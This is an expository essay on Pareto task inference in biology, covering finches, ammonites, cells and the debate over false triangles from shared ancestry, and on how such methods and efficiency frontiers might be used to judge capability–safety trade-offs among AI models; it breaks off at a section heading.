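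When biologists plot rodent species by the areas of their second and third molars relative to the first, the species fall near a line. Plant eaters, whose molars are roughly equal in size, are at one end, meat eaters are at the other, and omnivores are in between. Alon describes experiments that disturbed tooth development. Most of the altered teeth stayed near the line, but some ended up far from it. Rodents can evidently grow teeth that no species has, which supports the idea that selection keeps species near the line, although the way teeth develop also seems to help.

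The pattern also depends on how researchers treat size. When Shoval and colleagues plotted the raw areas instead of the ratios, they still found a line, but it was a different one. Species varied along it mainly by body size, and their diets no longer fell in order.

### Six assumptions

Sun and Zhang, in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* (2021), list what the theory takes for granted:

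1. How well a set of traits performs a task does not depend on the environment.
2. Doing better at any task raises fitness.
3. Each task has a single best combination of traits.
4. Performance at a task gets worse with distance from that combination.
5. The organisms have already evolved to the best traits for their environments.
6. The sample covers a wide and representative range of environments.

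The fifth matters most here. The proof shows where the best compromises lie, but real animals will be there only if evolution has eliminated the worse designs. Shoval and colleagues list reasons why it may not have. Chance can outweigh selection in a small population. The necessary mutations may never have arisen, or may not have had time to spread. A population can also get stuck at a local peak, where every small change lowers fitness even though a much better design exists farther away.

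Some of the other assumptions matter less. One is that distance from both archetypes is measured in the same way, though beak length might matter most for picking pollen and beak depth for cracking seeds. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) shows that if each task has its own measure of distance, the lines of equal performance around an archetype are ellipses instead of circles, and the frontier between two archetypes is usually a curve, part of a hyperbola. If one task has circles and the other has ellipses twice as long as they are wide, the curve strays from the straight line by at most a sixth of the distance between the archetypes. Very elongated ellipses bend it more and can break a three-task frontier into several pieces.

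A weaker result holds for almost any pattern of performance. No bird cracks seeds better than the seed archetype, so the seed archetype dominates any bird that is worse at picking pollen. A bird on the frontier must therefore pick pollen at least as well as the seed archetype. For the same reason, it must crack seeds at least as well as the pollen archetype. This usually confines the frontier to a region around and between the archetypes, though the region may be large.

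### How ParTI works

Alon's group turned the theory into a procedure called *Pareto task inference*, or ParTI. Its input is a table with one row for each animal or cell and one column for each trait. The user first reduces the traits to a few combined axes with principal component analysis, the technique Ren and colleagues used to build their capability score. For Darwin's ground finches, five measurements of body and beak reduce to two axes that account for 99% of the variation.

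Next, the user chooses the number of corners. The Weizmann Institute's *Pareto Task Inference (ParTI) method*, a guide to the software, recommends trying several numbers and stopping where another corner barely improves the fit. Schäfer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) add two criteria in *ParTIpy*, a newer version of the software. One penalises extra corners, and the other measures how much the corners move when the analysis is run on random resamples of the data.

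The software then fits the polytope. One common algorithm, archetypal analysis, treats each corner as a mixture of data points and each data point as a mixture of corners. Given a data table X, it looks for weight tables A and B that minimize the squared difference between X and ABX. Each row of A and B consists of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The corners are the rows of BX, and they always lie within the spread of the data. Other algorithms look for the smallest polytope that encloses all or nearly all of the points, which can put the corners outside the data.

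To judge the fit, ParTI compares the polytope with the data's *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would make around all the points. The *t-ratio* is the area of the polytope divided by the area of the hull, or the ratio of their volumes in three or more dimensions. (Some papers use the inverse.) A triangle that fits perfectly has a t-ratio of 1, and a looser fit has a higher one. The software then shuffles the values on each axis separately, which removes any relationship between the axes, and fits a new polytope. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times or more, and the p-value is the proportion of shuffled data sets that fit better than the real one. The finches have a t-ratio of 1.07, and none of 10,000 shuffled data sets came as close to a triangle.

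A low p-value shows that the trait data resemble a polytope, but not why. Sun and Zhang found that data produced without any optimisation often pass the test, partly because related species resemble each other. Adler, Tendler and colleagues call these criticisms baseless in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (2021).

Finally, the user tries to identify the task at each corner. ParTI sorts the points by their distance from each corner and tests which features are unusually common or strong among the nearest points. If the birds near one corner all eat large, hard seeds, the task there is probably cracking them.

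### An example with two traits

Suppose a biologist measures two traits of six animals and gets (1, 0), (9, 0), (9, 1), (1, 9), (0, 9) and (0, 1). The smallest triangle around these points has corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and its area is 50. The hull is the same triangle with a piece of area 0.5 missing at each corner, so its area is 48.5. The t-ratio is 50/48.5, or 1.03, so a triangle fits these points even better than it fits the finch data.

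Shuffling the second trait can put animals at all four corners of a square, with the other two inside it. The smallest triangle around a square has twice the square's area, so the t-ratio rises to 2. But 232 of the 720 possible shuffles happen to fit a triangle better than the original data does, with a lower t-ratio, which gives a p-value of 0.32. Six animals are too few to show anything, however neat their triangle looks. The Weizmann Institute's guide defines a large data set as one with at least 100 points in two dimensions or 1,000 in three. It recommends a different algorithm for smaller sets, though that cannot make up for a lack of data.

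### Ammonite shells

In *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015) tested the theory on 990 genera of ammonites, sea creatures with coiled shells that died out about 65 million years ago. They described each coil by W, the factor by which its radius grows with every turn, and D, the ratio of its inner radius to its outer one. On a plot of W against D, the genera filled a triangle. Mass extinctions killed nearly all ammonites more than once, and each time the survivors' descendants spread out again over roughly the same triangle. The triangles for any two of the three periods between extinctions shared 71% to 84% of the total area they covered.

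The researchers then compared the corners with separate estimates of which shell would perform best at three plausible tasks, a step that most uses of ParTI leave out.

| Task | Best shell (D, W) | Nearest corner (D, W) |
|---|---|---|
| Most internal space for the shell material | 0.67, 1.00 | 0.69, 1.35 |
| Least drag in water | 0, 1 | 0.003, 1.04 |
| Fastest growth in diameter | 0.12, 4.44 | 0.004, 4.59 |

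The matches are close but not equally convincing. D cannot be less than 0 and W cannot be less than 1, so the low-drag corner lies where the limits of the two measurements meet, and there might be a corner there whatever tasks shaped the shells. For growth, Tendler and colleagues devised their own formula by assuming that an animal makes shell in proportion to its body mass, and they acknowledge that other tasks, such as swimming, might explain the same corner. When they added a third trait, the shape of the shell's opening, the triangle became a pyramid with five corners. They tentatively attributed the two extra corners to a need for compact shells combined with one of the other tasks.

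### Human cells

*Pareto optimality reveals an atlas of cellular archetypes* (Crowley, Alon and Quake, 2026) applied ParTI on a much larger scale, to gene activity in more than 300,000 human cells. The researchers fitted polytopes separately to each cell type in each tissue of each donor, so that differences between people or organs could not create the shape. Of these 440 groups, 247 fitted a polytope significantly better than shuffled data did. By a looser standard, a significant fit in at least half the donors, 82 of the 110 cell types passed, and the researchers expected about seven of those to be false positives. Macrophages, a type of immune cell, had one archetype that specialised in showing fragments of invaders to other immune cells and another in causing inflammation.

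Crowley and colleagues also found unusually active genes at all 864 corners of the significant polytopes, and they take this as evidence that the polytopes are not statistical noise. This evidence seems weak because the same genes defined the axes, and cells at the far end of an axis will almost always have high activity in some of its genes. The ammonite study is more persuasive on this point because drag and shell economy were not among the traits that defined the triangle. Some cell archetypes also recurred in different donors and tissues, which is better evidence that the pattern is real but doesn't show that the cells are optimal.

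### What AI models would need

Nobody seems to have published an application of ParTI to the safety of AI models. The difficulty is in meeting ParTI's assumptions, not in running the software, since ParTIpy is free and can fit six archetypes to a million cells in under two minutes.

A researcher would first have to choose traits that are separate from the scores. Benchmark results measure performance, and the theorem does not imply that points in performance space should fill a triangle. Behaviours are an obvious alternative, such as how often a model refuses, asks for clarification or checks its work before acting. But some safety tests count refusals directly, so the same number would be both trait and score. A researcher could avoid this by treating the refusal rate as a trait and the harm users manage to cause as the performance.

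A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are traits in the strictest sense, but the distance between two sets of weights can be meaningless. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but not the model's behaviour, so performance does not reliably fall with distance. Weights are easier to compare between models fine-tuned from the same base model. Internal features, the patterns of activity that seem to represent particular concepts, might be even better traits to use if researchers could match them between models.

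Size would be a problem whichever traits a researcher chose, as it was with the rodents' teeth. If large models differ from small ones in most traits, the main axis of variation will reflect compute and may hide any conflict between capability and safety at a fixed budget.

It is also unclear whether AI models have archetypes. Increasing traits such as the number of parameters has often made models more capable, so these traits may have no best value until someone sets a limit on compute. There may also be many equally safe models. Shoval and colleagues showed that if a whole region of designs is best for one task, the frontier extends to the point in that region nearest the other archetype. This would be good news for AI, because some of the safest models might be much closer to the capability archetype than others. And if capability and safety depended on entirely different traits, one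 model could be best at both, and there would be no trade-off.

The ammonites' archetypes apparently stayed in place for roughly 300 million years because the physics of shells and water did not change. But an AI archetype might move whenever someone invents a new training method.

AI development resembles natural selection in some ways, because training repeatedly adjusts a model to score better on an objective, developers discard the versions that do worse, and customers abandon products that disappoint them. But the theory requires success to depend on every task. If customers reward capability and hardly notice safety, models will gather near the capability archetype and none will be near the safety archetype. Developers also produce few models and copy each other's methods, and their models change in the directions those methods make easy, as Fraebel's bacteria did. Even the 192 models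 in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would be a small sample for fitting a three-dimensional polytope, and many models are variants of one another.

### Why the shape cannot measure the distance to the frontier

Even if all of this worked, the biggest obstacle would remain, which is that ParTI assumes the organisms are on the frontier and so cannot measure how far they are from it. Suppose the true archetypes for the six invented animals are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), but every animal has 5 more of each trait than before. All six now lie outside the true triangle, and for each of them, some achievable animal would do better at every task. But the animals still form the same shape, with the same t-ratio of 1.03, so ParTI would put the corners at (5, 5), (15, 5) and (5, 15) and treat animals that are far from optimal as the best possible. Similarly, if every AI developer made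 the same mistake, their models could form a perfect triangle far from the true frontier.

A poor fit is no easier to interpret. Crowley and colleagues give several possible reasons for one, and Shoval and colleagues add others.

| Possible reason for a poor fit | What it would mean for AI models |
|---|---|
| The designs are not optimal | Developers could build models that are better at everything |
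| The tasks do not conflict | One model could be best at both capability and safety |
| The frontier is curved | There may be a genuine trade-off that a flat-sided shape describes badly |
| Separate groups of traits serve separate tasks | There may be several independent trade-offs; two lines, for instance, combine into a four-cornered shape |
| There are too few data points | There may be a polytope that the test is too weak to detect |
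| Important traits are missing | The plot may hide one of the archetypes |

A regulator who saw a poor fit could not tell whether developers had plenty of room to improve or faced a real tradeoff along a curved frontier.

Measuring performance would help test the theory in a particular case. It would count against the theory if a generalist from the middle of the polytope beat the specialists near a corner at their own task, or if a new variant beat the existing designs at every task. These tests are fairly easy with AI models, because developers already score their models on many tasks and can train new variants far faster than a species evolves. But biologists work in trait space largely because they do not know the tasks or cannot measure performance at them. An AI researcher who has reasonable scores for capability and safety can compare models directly on those scores and see that F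 dominates A without fitting any shape to their traits.

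## False frontiers from shared ancestry, in species and in AI models

Trait data can form a convincing triangle even when evolution has optimised nothing. Suppose three ancestral species happened to differ in size and shape, and each left thirty descendants that still resemble it. The ninety species form three clumps on a plot, and any three clumps that are not in a line make a triangle. ParTI's shuffling treats the species as independent and breaks up the clumps, so the real data look unusually triangular by comparison, even though they amount to little more than three independent observations. The same mistake is possible with language models, because many of them descend from a few base models.

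Within a year of the original theory, Edelaar (2013) argued in *Comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"* that the data points may not be independent in most, and possibly all, of the theory's examples. The finch data, for instance, covered many birds but only six species. According to Sun and Zhang, Shoval and colleagues replied with a different test, which showed that two axes captured more of the variation in the real measurements than in shuffled ones. Sun and Zhang object that almost any biological data would pass this test, because an animal's traits nearly always vary together.

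### Triangles without selection

Sun and Zhang measured how often ancestry misleads ParTI. They generated random family trees of 100 species and let 100 traits drift along the branches without selection. At the usual threshold of P < 0.05, ParTI should have found a significant polytope in about 5 of 100 such data sets, but it did so in 75. When they used star-shaped trees, in which every species branches directly from the common ancestor, so no two are more closely related than any others, ParTI found no significant polytopes.

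ParTI's last step, which looks for features that are unusually common near each corner, gave almost no protection against false frontiers. Sun and Zhang let 100 random yes-or-no features evolve along the same trees. In 72 of the 75 false cases, every corner had at least one feature that was unusually common near it, presumably because close relatives share these features too.

Groups within a single species also produce false frontiers. In simulations of African, European and Asian populations, again without selection, ParTI found a significant triangle more than 95% of the time, with one population at each corner. When the simulated people migrated between populations ten times as often, the significant triangles disappeared.

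Sun and Zhang also wanted real data that evolution could not have optimised, so they used measurements of gene activity in 1,484 strains of yeast, each missing a different gene. ParTI fitted a triangle (P = 0.002) whose corners plausibly corresponded to running the cell's mitochondria, processing carbohydrates and making proteins. But the laboratory had also measured ordinary yeast alongside each strain, and those 1,484 measurements of the same ordinary strain formed a very similar triangle. The positions of the deletion strains and their ordinary partners along the main axis had a correlation of 0.96, so the deletions contributed almost nothing to the shape. Sun and Zhang attributed at least part of it to small differences between batches of the experiment.

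Adler and colleagues suggest instead that the batches grew in slightly different conditions and that yeast has evolved to adjust its gene activity to such differences, in which case the triangle reflects real adaptation. That is possible, but they did not test it. Accepting this explanation would also make ParTI hard to refute, since almost any unexpected triangle in living cells could count as an adaptive response to something. Their evidence that ParTI does not find a triangle in everything is more persuasive. When they kept only the 703 strains whose gene activity differed significantly from that of ordinary yeast, the triangle was no longer significant (P = 0.64).

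### Trying many analyses

Sun and Zhang admit that the yeast triangle became significant only after they had tried a couple of ways of preparing the data. For example, they did not take logarithms of gene activity, although ParTI's manual recommends it. ParTI's developers had also skipped that step in an earlier study.

To see how much such choices matter, Sun and Zhang generated random traits for 1,000 unrelated individuals. A single analysis with fixed rules gave a false positive in 4% of data sets. They then discarded traits with low averages or little variation, using ten cutoffs, and analysed each version with and without rescaling. At least one of the resulting 40 analyses gave a false positive in 81% of data sets. If the 40 analyses were independent and each had a 4% error rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 80% (1 − 0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 0.80).

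Adler and colleagues reply that a simulation like this would discredit any method that requires data preparation. They say they used standard methods, checked whether results survived other reasonable choices, and published only those that did. Sun and Zhang do not identify a published triangle that depended on such a search, but their simulation shows how large the danger is. They propose choosing the analysis before seeing the data, which would take researchers little effort.

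Researchers using newer software still have some discretion over how many corners to fit. In Schäfer and colleagues' analysis of heart cells, two of their three criteria supported four corners. They chose three corners because the position of one of the four varied too much when they resampled the data. Their choice is sensible and they explain it, but another team could have justified four.

### Tests that use the family tree

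Mikami and Iwasaki (2021), in *The flipping t-ratio test*, tried to correct for ancestry directly. Their method uses the family tree to estimate the traits of ancestors, then generates artificial species that differ from their relatives by as much as the real species do. A polytope counts as significant only if it fits the real species better than polytopes fit the artificial ones. The finches and the ammonites failed this test, as did a triangle that other researchers had found in the body mass and lifespan of mammals.

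Adler and colleagues object that the artificial species are unrealistic. Some have traits ten or more times outside the real range, and the triangles around the artificial ammonites are on average 13 times as large as the real one. Size alone does not affect the t-ratio, but if a few extreme outliers determine the outline of a data set, a triangle may fit it well wherever the other points lie, and the real triangle will no longer stand out. The flipping test also missed triangles in control data with a star-shaped tree, where shared ancestry could not have been the problem.

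Adler and colleagues propose a simpler test called *SibSwap*. It shuffles each trait's values only among siblings, meaning species that share an immediate ancestor. Each group of siblings keeps its own trait values, so no value falls outside the range of the real data.

The six invented animals from the previous section show how it works. Suppose they form three pairs of siblings.

| Siblings | Real traits | After swapping the second trait |
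|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (9, 0) and (9, 1) | (9, 1) and (9, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (1, 9) and (0, 9) | (1, 9) and (0, 9) |
| Pair 3 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 0) |

A swap in pair 1 or pair 2 leaves the same points on the plot. A swap in pair 3 fills in the corner at (0, 0) and lowers the t-ratio from 1.03 to 1.02, a slightly better fit. Each pair may or may not swap, which gives eight equally likely outcomes. The four in which pair 3 swaps fit better than the real data, so the p-value is 0.5. The triangle may exist only because each family occupies its own corner.

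Now suppose (9, 0) and (0, 9) were siblings. A swap would move them to (9, 9) and (0, 0), and (9, 9) is far outside the triangle. If swaps often move siblings outside the triangle, the real data fit the triangle much better than the shuffled data do, and the p-value is low. The relatives must have spread across the triangle without leaving it, which is hard to explain by inheritance alone.

With SibSwap, the ammonite triangle remained significant (P = 0.012), as did the mammal triangle (P = 0.024). Adler and colleagues explain that shell shape, body mass and lifespan can change quickly as new species form, so sibling species can differ in these traits.

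They also adapted the test to populations by shuffling only within each group. A triangle from brain tumours remained significant (P < 0.001), while Sun and Zhang's simulated populations gave P = 0.09. The test correctly found the simulated triangle non-significant, but only narrowly, since a false triangle should usually score far above 0.05.

### What each side established

Sun and Zhang showed that a low p-value from ParTI's standard test is weak evidence when the organisms are related. Adler and colleagues reject the criticisms but agree that the original shuffle ignores ancestry and can make a triangle look more significant than it is. SibSwap was designed to fix this. But Sun and Zhang go too far when they say that almost all published ParTI results should be considered false until better methods confirm them. Results from an unreliable test are unproven rather than false, and some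 of the triangles have other support.

The ammonites offer the most evidence that their triangle is not just a product of shared ancestry, because they refilled much the same one after mass extinctions that left only about five genera in one case and two in the other. Sun and Zhang concede that this argument seems valid, but note that few other data sets include such an extinction and that the flipping test still rejected the ammonite triangle. Given the outliers in that test, the extinctions seem to be better evidence.

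SibSwap can miss a real triangle, because siblings are often so alike that swapping their traits changes little. A significant result also does not prove that selection made the triangle. If embryos cannot develop into shapes outside a triangle, siblings will stay inside it too. Ruling this out takes other evidence, such as the experiments in which rodents grew teeth that no species has.

SibSwap's result can depend on how a family is defined. Koçillari, Cattelan and colleagues (2024), in *Tetrapod sperm length evolution in relation to body mass*, plotted 1,388 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found a triangle. Using a family tree that covered nearly all of them, they ran SibSwap many times, each time grouping species that shared an ancestor alive at a given date. The triangle was significant when the groups dated back more than about 65 million years, but not when they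 were younger and therefore smaller.

Such a result may mean that close relatives account for the triangle, or that they are too similar for a shuffle to reveal anything. Koçillari and colleagues tried to find out which by averaging each young group and shuffling the averages among all the groups. The triangle passed this test, and they concluded that ancestry did not threaten it. Averaging removes the influence of recent ancestors, but the shuffle again treats the groups as unrelated, so the influence of older ancestors remains. Using both tests is better than using either alone, though neither controls for ancestry at every depth at once.

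They also found that the test needs a lot of data. When they ran SibSwap on random samples of less than 20% of the species, the triangle was consistently not significant.

### How many independent AI models are there?

Developers who want a specialised language model usually fine-tune a published base model. Others train a new model on the answers of an older one, called its teacher, or on web pages that many other developers also use. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) reported in *PhyloLM* that a few hundred new language models appeared every day on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and that few came with details of their training.

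Fine-tuned models can inherit safety problems from their base model. One example is weakness to adversarial prompts, which people design to make a model misbehave. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that prompts optimised against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised against unrelated models. If a base model is easy to trick, a hundred of its descendants may have low safety scores for that one reason.

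Suppose 1,000 fine-tuned models come in equal numbers from five base models, and the safety scores of any two models with the same base have a correlation of 0.8. By the standard formula for clustered samples, they tell a researcher as much about average safety as

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.8) ≈ 6

independent models would. The correlation is invented, but even at 0.2 the answer is only about 24.

Shared ancestry can easily produce a false trade-off. Imagine three base models, of which the most capable is the least safe and the least capable is the safest. If each has 100 descendants with scores close to its own, a plot of all 300 shows a clear downward slope with a tiny p-value. But three base models would fall in this order one time in six even if safety were unrelated to capability.

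Schäfer and colleagues faced a similar problem with 147,000 cells from only 42 hearts. To compare healthy with diseased hearts, they averaged the cells from each heart and compared the 42 averages. An AI researcher could likewise average the models descended from each base model, but would then have very few points left.

### Reconstructing the family trees of language models

Correcting for shared ancestry requires knowing which models are related. Developers' accounts are often missing or wrong, so researchers have tried to infer family trees from the models' behaviour.

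Yax and colleagues borrowed a method from population genetics. They treated each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and each possible continuation of the prompt as a variant of that gene. They gave every model 128 unfinished pieces of text and sampled 32 short continuations of each. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of two models' answers that consist of a given continuation, the similarity of the models is

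S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

where the sums run over all prompts and continuations. S is 0 if the models never give the same continuation and 1 if they give every continuation equally often. A standard algorithm then joins similar models into a tree.

Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. With mathematics prompts, it recovered the exact family tree of five fine-tuned descendants of Mistral 7B whose history was known. With computer code prompts, it recovered the branches but misplaced the root. Among all the models, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters. OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW were mixed together even though different organisations had made them, and Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Shared training data can therefore make two models look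 related even if neither descends from the other.

These similarities also predicted benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues trained a predictor on every family but one and tested it on the one left out. Across six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68. Models that answer alike evidently tend to score alike, so their scores are not independent evidence. But the result does not show that ancestry is the cause, since two unrelated models may give the same answers because both are right.

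Other methods find similar patterns. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a tree from differences in how models behave. The tree broadly recovered the order in which models had appeared, such as Llama 2 before Llama 3, without using release dates. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared models by the first token they produce. For 59.5% of 163 models, the most similar other model came from the same documented family, compared with 18.4% by chance. But when the same study divided the models into 19 clusters, the clusters matched the families hardly better than chance. Shuffling within families requires identifying all the members of each family, which is much harder than finding one close relative.

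Similarity also cannot show which of two models came first. To infer the order, Ogawa and colleagues rely on fine-tuning raising the probability a model assigns to its training examples, an increase that partly persists in the model's descendants. Suppose a base model is fine-tuned on mathematics, and the resulting model is then fine-tuned on translation. The final model assigns higher probability than its parent to the translation examples only, but higher probability than the base model to both sets of examples. The method therefore looks for a candidate parent from which a model differs on exactly one task, then finds the tree that fits best overall.

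Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small trees they had built themselves, each with seven or nine models. Their method identified the right parent for 74% of models when it could use the actual training examples, and for 56% when it had only similar ones. Random guessing would be right about 16% of the time. When the weights were available, simply comparing them found every parent–child link, but not its direction. Their method assumes that someone knows all the fine-tuning tasks and that no model in the tree is missing. It also excludes merged models, which don't fit on a tree because they combine the weights of two or more parents.

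### Shuffling scores within a family

A researcher with a reliable list of families could borrow the idea behind SibSwap. Nobody seems to have done this for safety and capability, but the procedure would be simple:

1. Choose the models, the two scores and the families before looking at any results.
2. Calculate the correlation between safety and capability across all the models.
3. Shuffle the safety scores among models that share a base model, and leave the capability scores where they are.
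4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times and count how often the correlation is at least as negative as the real one.

Suppose three models descend from one base and three from another, with these invented scores:

| Base model | Capability and safety of its descendants |
|---|---|
| P | (58, 88), (60, 90), (62, 92) |
| Q | (78, 68), (80, 70), (82, 72) |

Within each family, the more capable models are also safer, but across all six models the correlation is −0.95, which looks like a severe trade-off. This negative correlation comes entirely from the difference between families P and Q. The overall covariance is the sum of the covariance between the family averages, here −100, and the average covariance within families, here +2.7. Shuffling within families doesn't change the first term and makes the second zero on average. All 36 possible arrangements give a correlation at least as negative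 as the real one, so the p-value is 1.

A low p-value would rule out a chance alignment of a few base models. The test would also largely avoid the problem that van Noordwijk and de Jong described, because models with the same base share its pretraining compute and much of its developer's skill. But the developers in a family may all have used the same safety training method, and the test would then detect only the capability lost to that method.

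The test would also assume that safety scores are interchangeable within a family, which is false if some members are more closely related than others. For example, if fifty descendants of one base model were trained on the same popular dataset, the shuffle would count that dataset's effect fifty times. Researchers could average such near-copies or shuffle scores only among true siblings. Shared teachers are harder to handle, because models in several families may have been trained on one teacher's answers. Merged models belong to more than one family, so it may be safest to leave them out.

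As a further check, suggested by the yeast data, a researcher could score one unchanged model many times with different wording, settings and automated graders, and see whether its scores also form a slope. If a strict grader marks down harmless answers as well as harmful ones, switching graders could create an apparent trade-off. Choosing among tests is just as misleading as choosing among cutoffs. A researcher could report either a strongly positive or a strongly negative correlation with capability, depending on which of the safety tests studied by Ren and colleagues they chose.

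A high p-value would be harder to interpret, because a family may be too small or its members too alike to show a real conflict. More seriously, some trade-offs may arise during pretraining. Suppose filtering dangerous chemistry out of the pretraining data makes a model safer but worse at science. Every descendant of the filtered model inherits both effects, so the conflict appears only between families, where the shuffle cannot detect it. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare base models that differ in little besides their filtering, and would probably have to train them for the purpose.

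## Estimating distance from the best models observed

Model B beats model E on both scores, so E's developer has room to improve, but the comparison alone does not show how much. Economists have long measured such gaps for farms, banks, hospitals and police departments, and some researchers now apply the same methods to language models. Free disposal hull and data envelopment analysis draw a boundary around the best performers observed and treat every score as exact. Stochastic frontier analysis and high-quantile regression fit a curve and allow some scores to lie above it. All four measure distance from best practice among existing models, because there are no data on models that nobody has built.

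### Comparing a model with its best single rival

*Free disposal hull* assumes as little as possible. If a developer can build a model with certain scores, the method assumes that someone could also build a worse one with the same resources, and it assumes nothing else about what is achievable. To measure E's distance, a researcher takes each rival that used no more compute than E and asks by what factor both of E's scores could rise before one of them passed the rival's. E's distance is the largest such factor:

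φ = the maximum, over all rivals j, of min(cⱼ/56, sⱼ/70)

where cⱼ and sⱼ are the rival's capability and safety, and 56 and 70 are E's.

| Rival | Capability relative to E | Safety relative to E | Smaller ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (60, 90) | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| B (80, 80) | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| C (90, 50) | 1.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The largest factor, 1.14, comes from B. Both of E's scores could rise by 14%, to 64 and 80, because B scores at least that high on each.

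### Allowing mixtures of models

*Data envelopment analysis*, or DEA, is the method that Charnes and colleagues introduced for rating schools. It adds the assumption that any weighted average of achievable scores is also achievable. Let xⱼ be the compute that model j used and λⱼ its share in the mixture. The researcher looks for the shares that make φ as large as possible while meeting these conditions:

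- Σλⱼcⱼ ≥ φ × 56
- Σλⱼsⱼ ≥ φ × 70
- Σλⱼxⱼ ≤ the compute that E used
- Σλⱼ = 1, and no share is negative

For E, the best mixture is four-sevenths A and three-sevenths B, which scores 68.6 on capability and 85.7 on safety, so the factor is 1.22. Free disposal hull is the same problem, except that every share must be 0 or 1.

Letting E's developer choose how much each score counts gives the same answer. The choice that favors E most is to count safety twice as heavily as capability, which gives E a total of 56 + 2 × 70 = 196. A and B each get 240, and 240/196 is again 1.22. However the developer weights the two scores, some other model's total is at least 22% higher than E's.

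Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues (2022) applied DEA to 14 language models in *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis*. They describe the other common form of the method, which holds a model's performance fixed and calculates how far its resources could shrink. The original version of DEA assumed constant returns to scale, so that doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. Zhou and colleagues point out that this suits language models badly, because longer training usually brings diminishing returns. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 removes the assumption. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of inputs and outputs is subjective.

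A company could match the average scores of a mixture of models by sending four-sevenths of its requests to A and the rest to B at random. But averages can be a poor guide to safety, because someone who wants a harmful answer that only B would give can keep asking. After five attempts, the chance of having reached B at least once is 94%.

For capability, the assumption may be too pessimistic, because a company can do better than choosing at random. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith et al., 2026) studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated the best possible performance at each cost if someone always picked the right model and the right answer. It concludes that comparing single models greatly understates what the models can do collectively. Nobody could pick that well in practice, since it requires knowing which answers are correct, but a good routing system might capture part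 of the gain.

### What happens when a better model appears

Once F (85, 90) exists, its scores are 1.52 and 1.29 times E's. Free disposal hull uses the smaller ratio, so it gives a factor of 1.29. DEA also gives 1.29, because no mixture can have a safety score above 90. E's measured distance has grown from 14% or 22% to 29%, although E itself has not changed.

If F kept to the same limits as E, its scores were achievable all along, so E was always at least 29% short. Distances from best practice are therefore lower bounds on the distance to the true frontier. Both bounds depend on accurate scores, and the bound from DEA also depends on mixtures being achievable. If F used ten times as much compute as E, it would not belong in the comparison, and the factors would return to 1.14 and 1.22.

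A factor of 1 may mean very little. F dominates A, but A's factor is still 1.00 because A cannot raise *both* scores without passing F on safety. Researchers catch such cases with a second calculation of slack, the remaining room to improve any single score. A model that refused every request would also get a factor of 1, simply because of its extreme safety score.

The size of the factor also depends on the scales used. Suppose the safety test consisted of yes-or-no questions, so that guessing would earn 50 points, and a researcher subtracted those 50 points from every model's safety score. Before F appeared, E's factor under free disposal hull would rise from 1.14 to 1.43. The subtraction doesn't change which models dominate E, so the finding that they dominate it is more reliable than any percentage. Giving the gap in points may also be more useful. Judging by B, E could gain 24 points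 of capability without losing any safety.

### Separating bad luck from inefficiency

A model may fall short of the boundary because its developer made poor choices or because it was unlucky on the test. *Stochastic frontier analysis*, which two groups of economists developed independently in 1977, tries to tell these apart. Makieła and Mazur (2020), in *Stochastic Frontier Analysis with Generalized Errors*, give the standard equation:

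ln y = ln g(x; β) + v − u

Here y is the output, and g is the most a producer could get from inputs x, with parameters β that the researcher estimates. The noise v can be positive or negative, but the inefficiency u cannot be negative. For AI models, y could be capability, and x could include compute and the safety score. The curve g would then estimate c*(s), the highest capability achievable with safety of at least s, at each level of compute.

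The method assumes that noise is symmetric around zero, that noise and inefficiency are unrelated, and that each producer's values are independent of the others'. Related models violate the last assumption. If skilled developers achieve both higher safety and lower inefficiency, x and u are also correlated, and the method will underestimate the conflict between capability and safety.

Noise puts as many producers above the curve as below it, but inefficiency only pulls them down, so a long lower tail is a sign of inefficiency. How much inefficiency it implies depends on the distribution the researcher assumes for u, usually either exponential or half-normal (a bell curve with its negative half folded over). For the same amount of asymmetry, the half-normal implies an average inefficiency 1.67 times as large as the exponential does. A researcher who went by asymmetry alone might therefore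 estimate a shortfall of about 6% with the exponential and about 10% with the half-normal from the same data.

Makieła and Mazur note that theory gives little guidance on which shape is right. One proposed shape, the lognormal, practically rules out full efficiency before the data are considered. They recommend fitting a very general family of shapes and averaging over the plausible ones, which is sensible but needs a lot of data.

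Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, borrowed part of this approach to predict the benchmark scores of large models from those of smaller ones. They assumed that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning, explain a model's scores on 12 benchmarks, and that each skill depends on size and training data as follows:

skill = α + β₁ log(size) + β₂ log(tokens) + β₃ log(size) × log(tokens)

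The three slopes are the same for all 30 model families, but each family has its own α, which Maia Polo and colleagues interpret as its efficiency at turning compute into skill. A researcher could subtract each family's α from the highest one to measure its distance from the best family. This distance wouldn't explain why a family lags, because α covers everything that distinguishes a family, including the quality of its data and its post-training. The equation also has no separate term for one-sided inefficiency.

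### Following the top 2%

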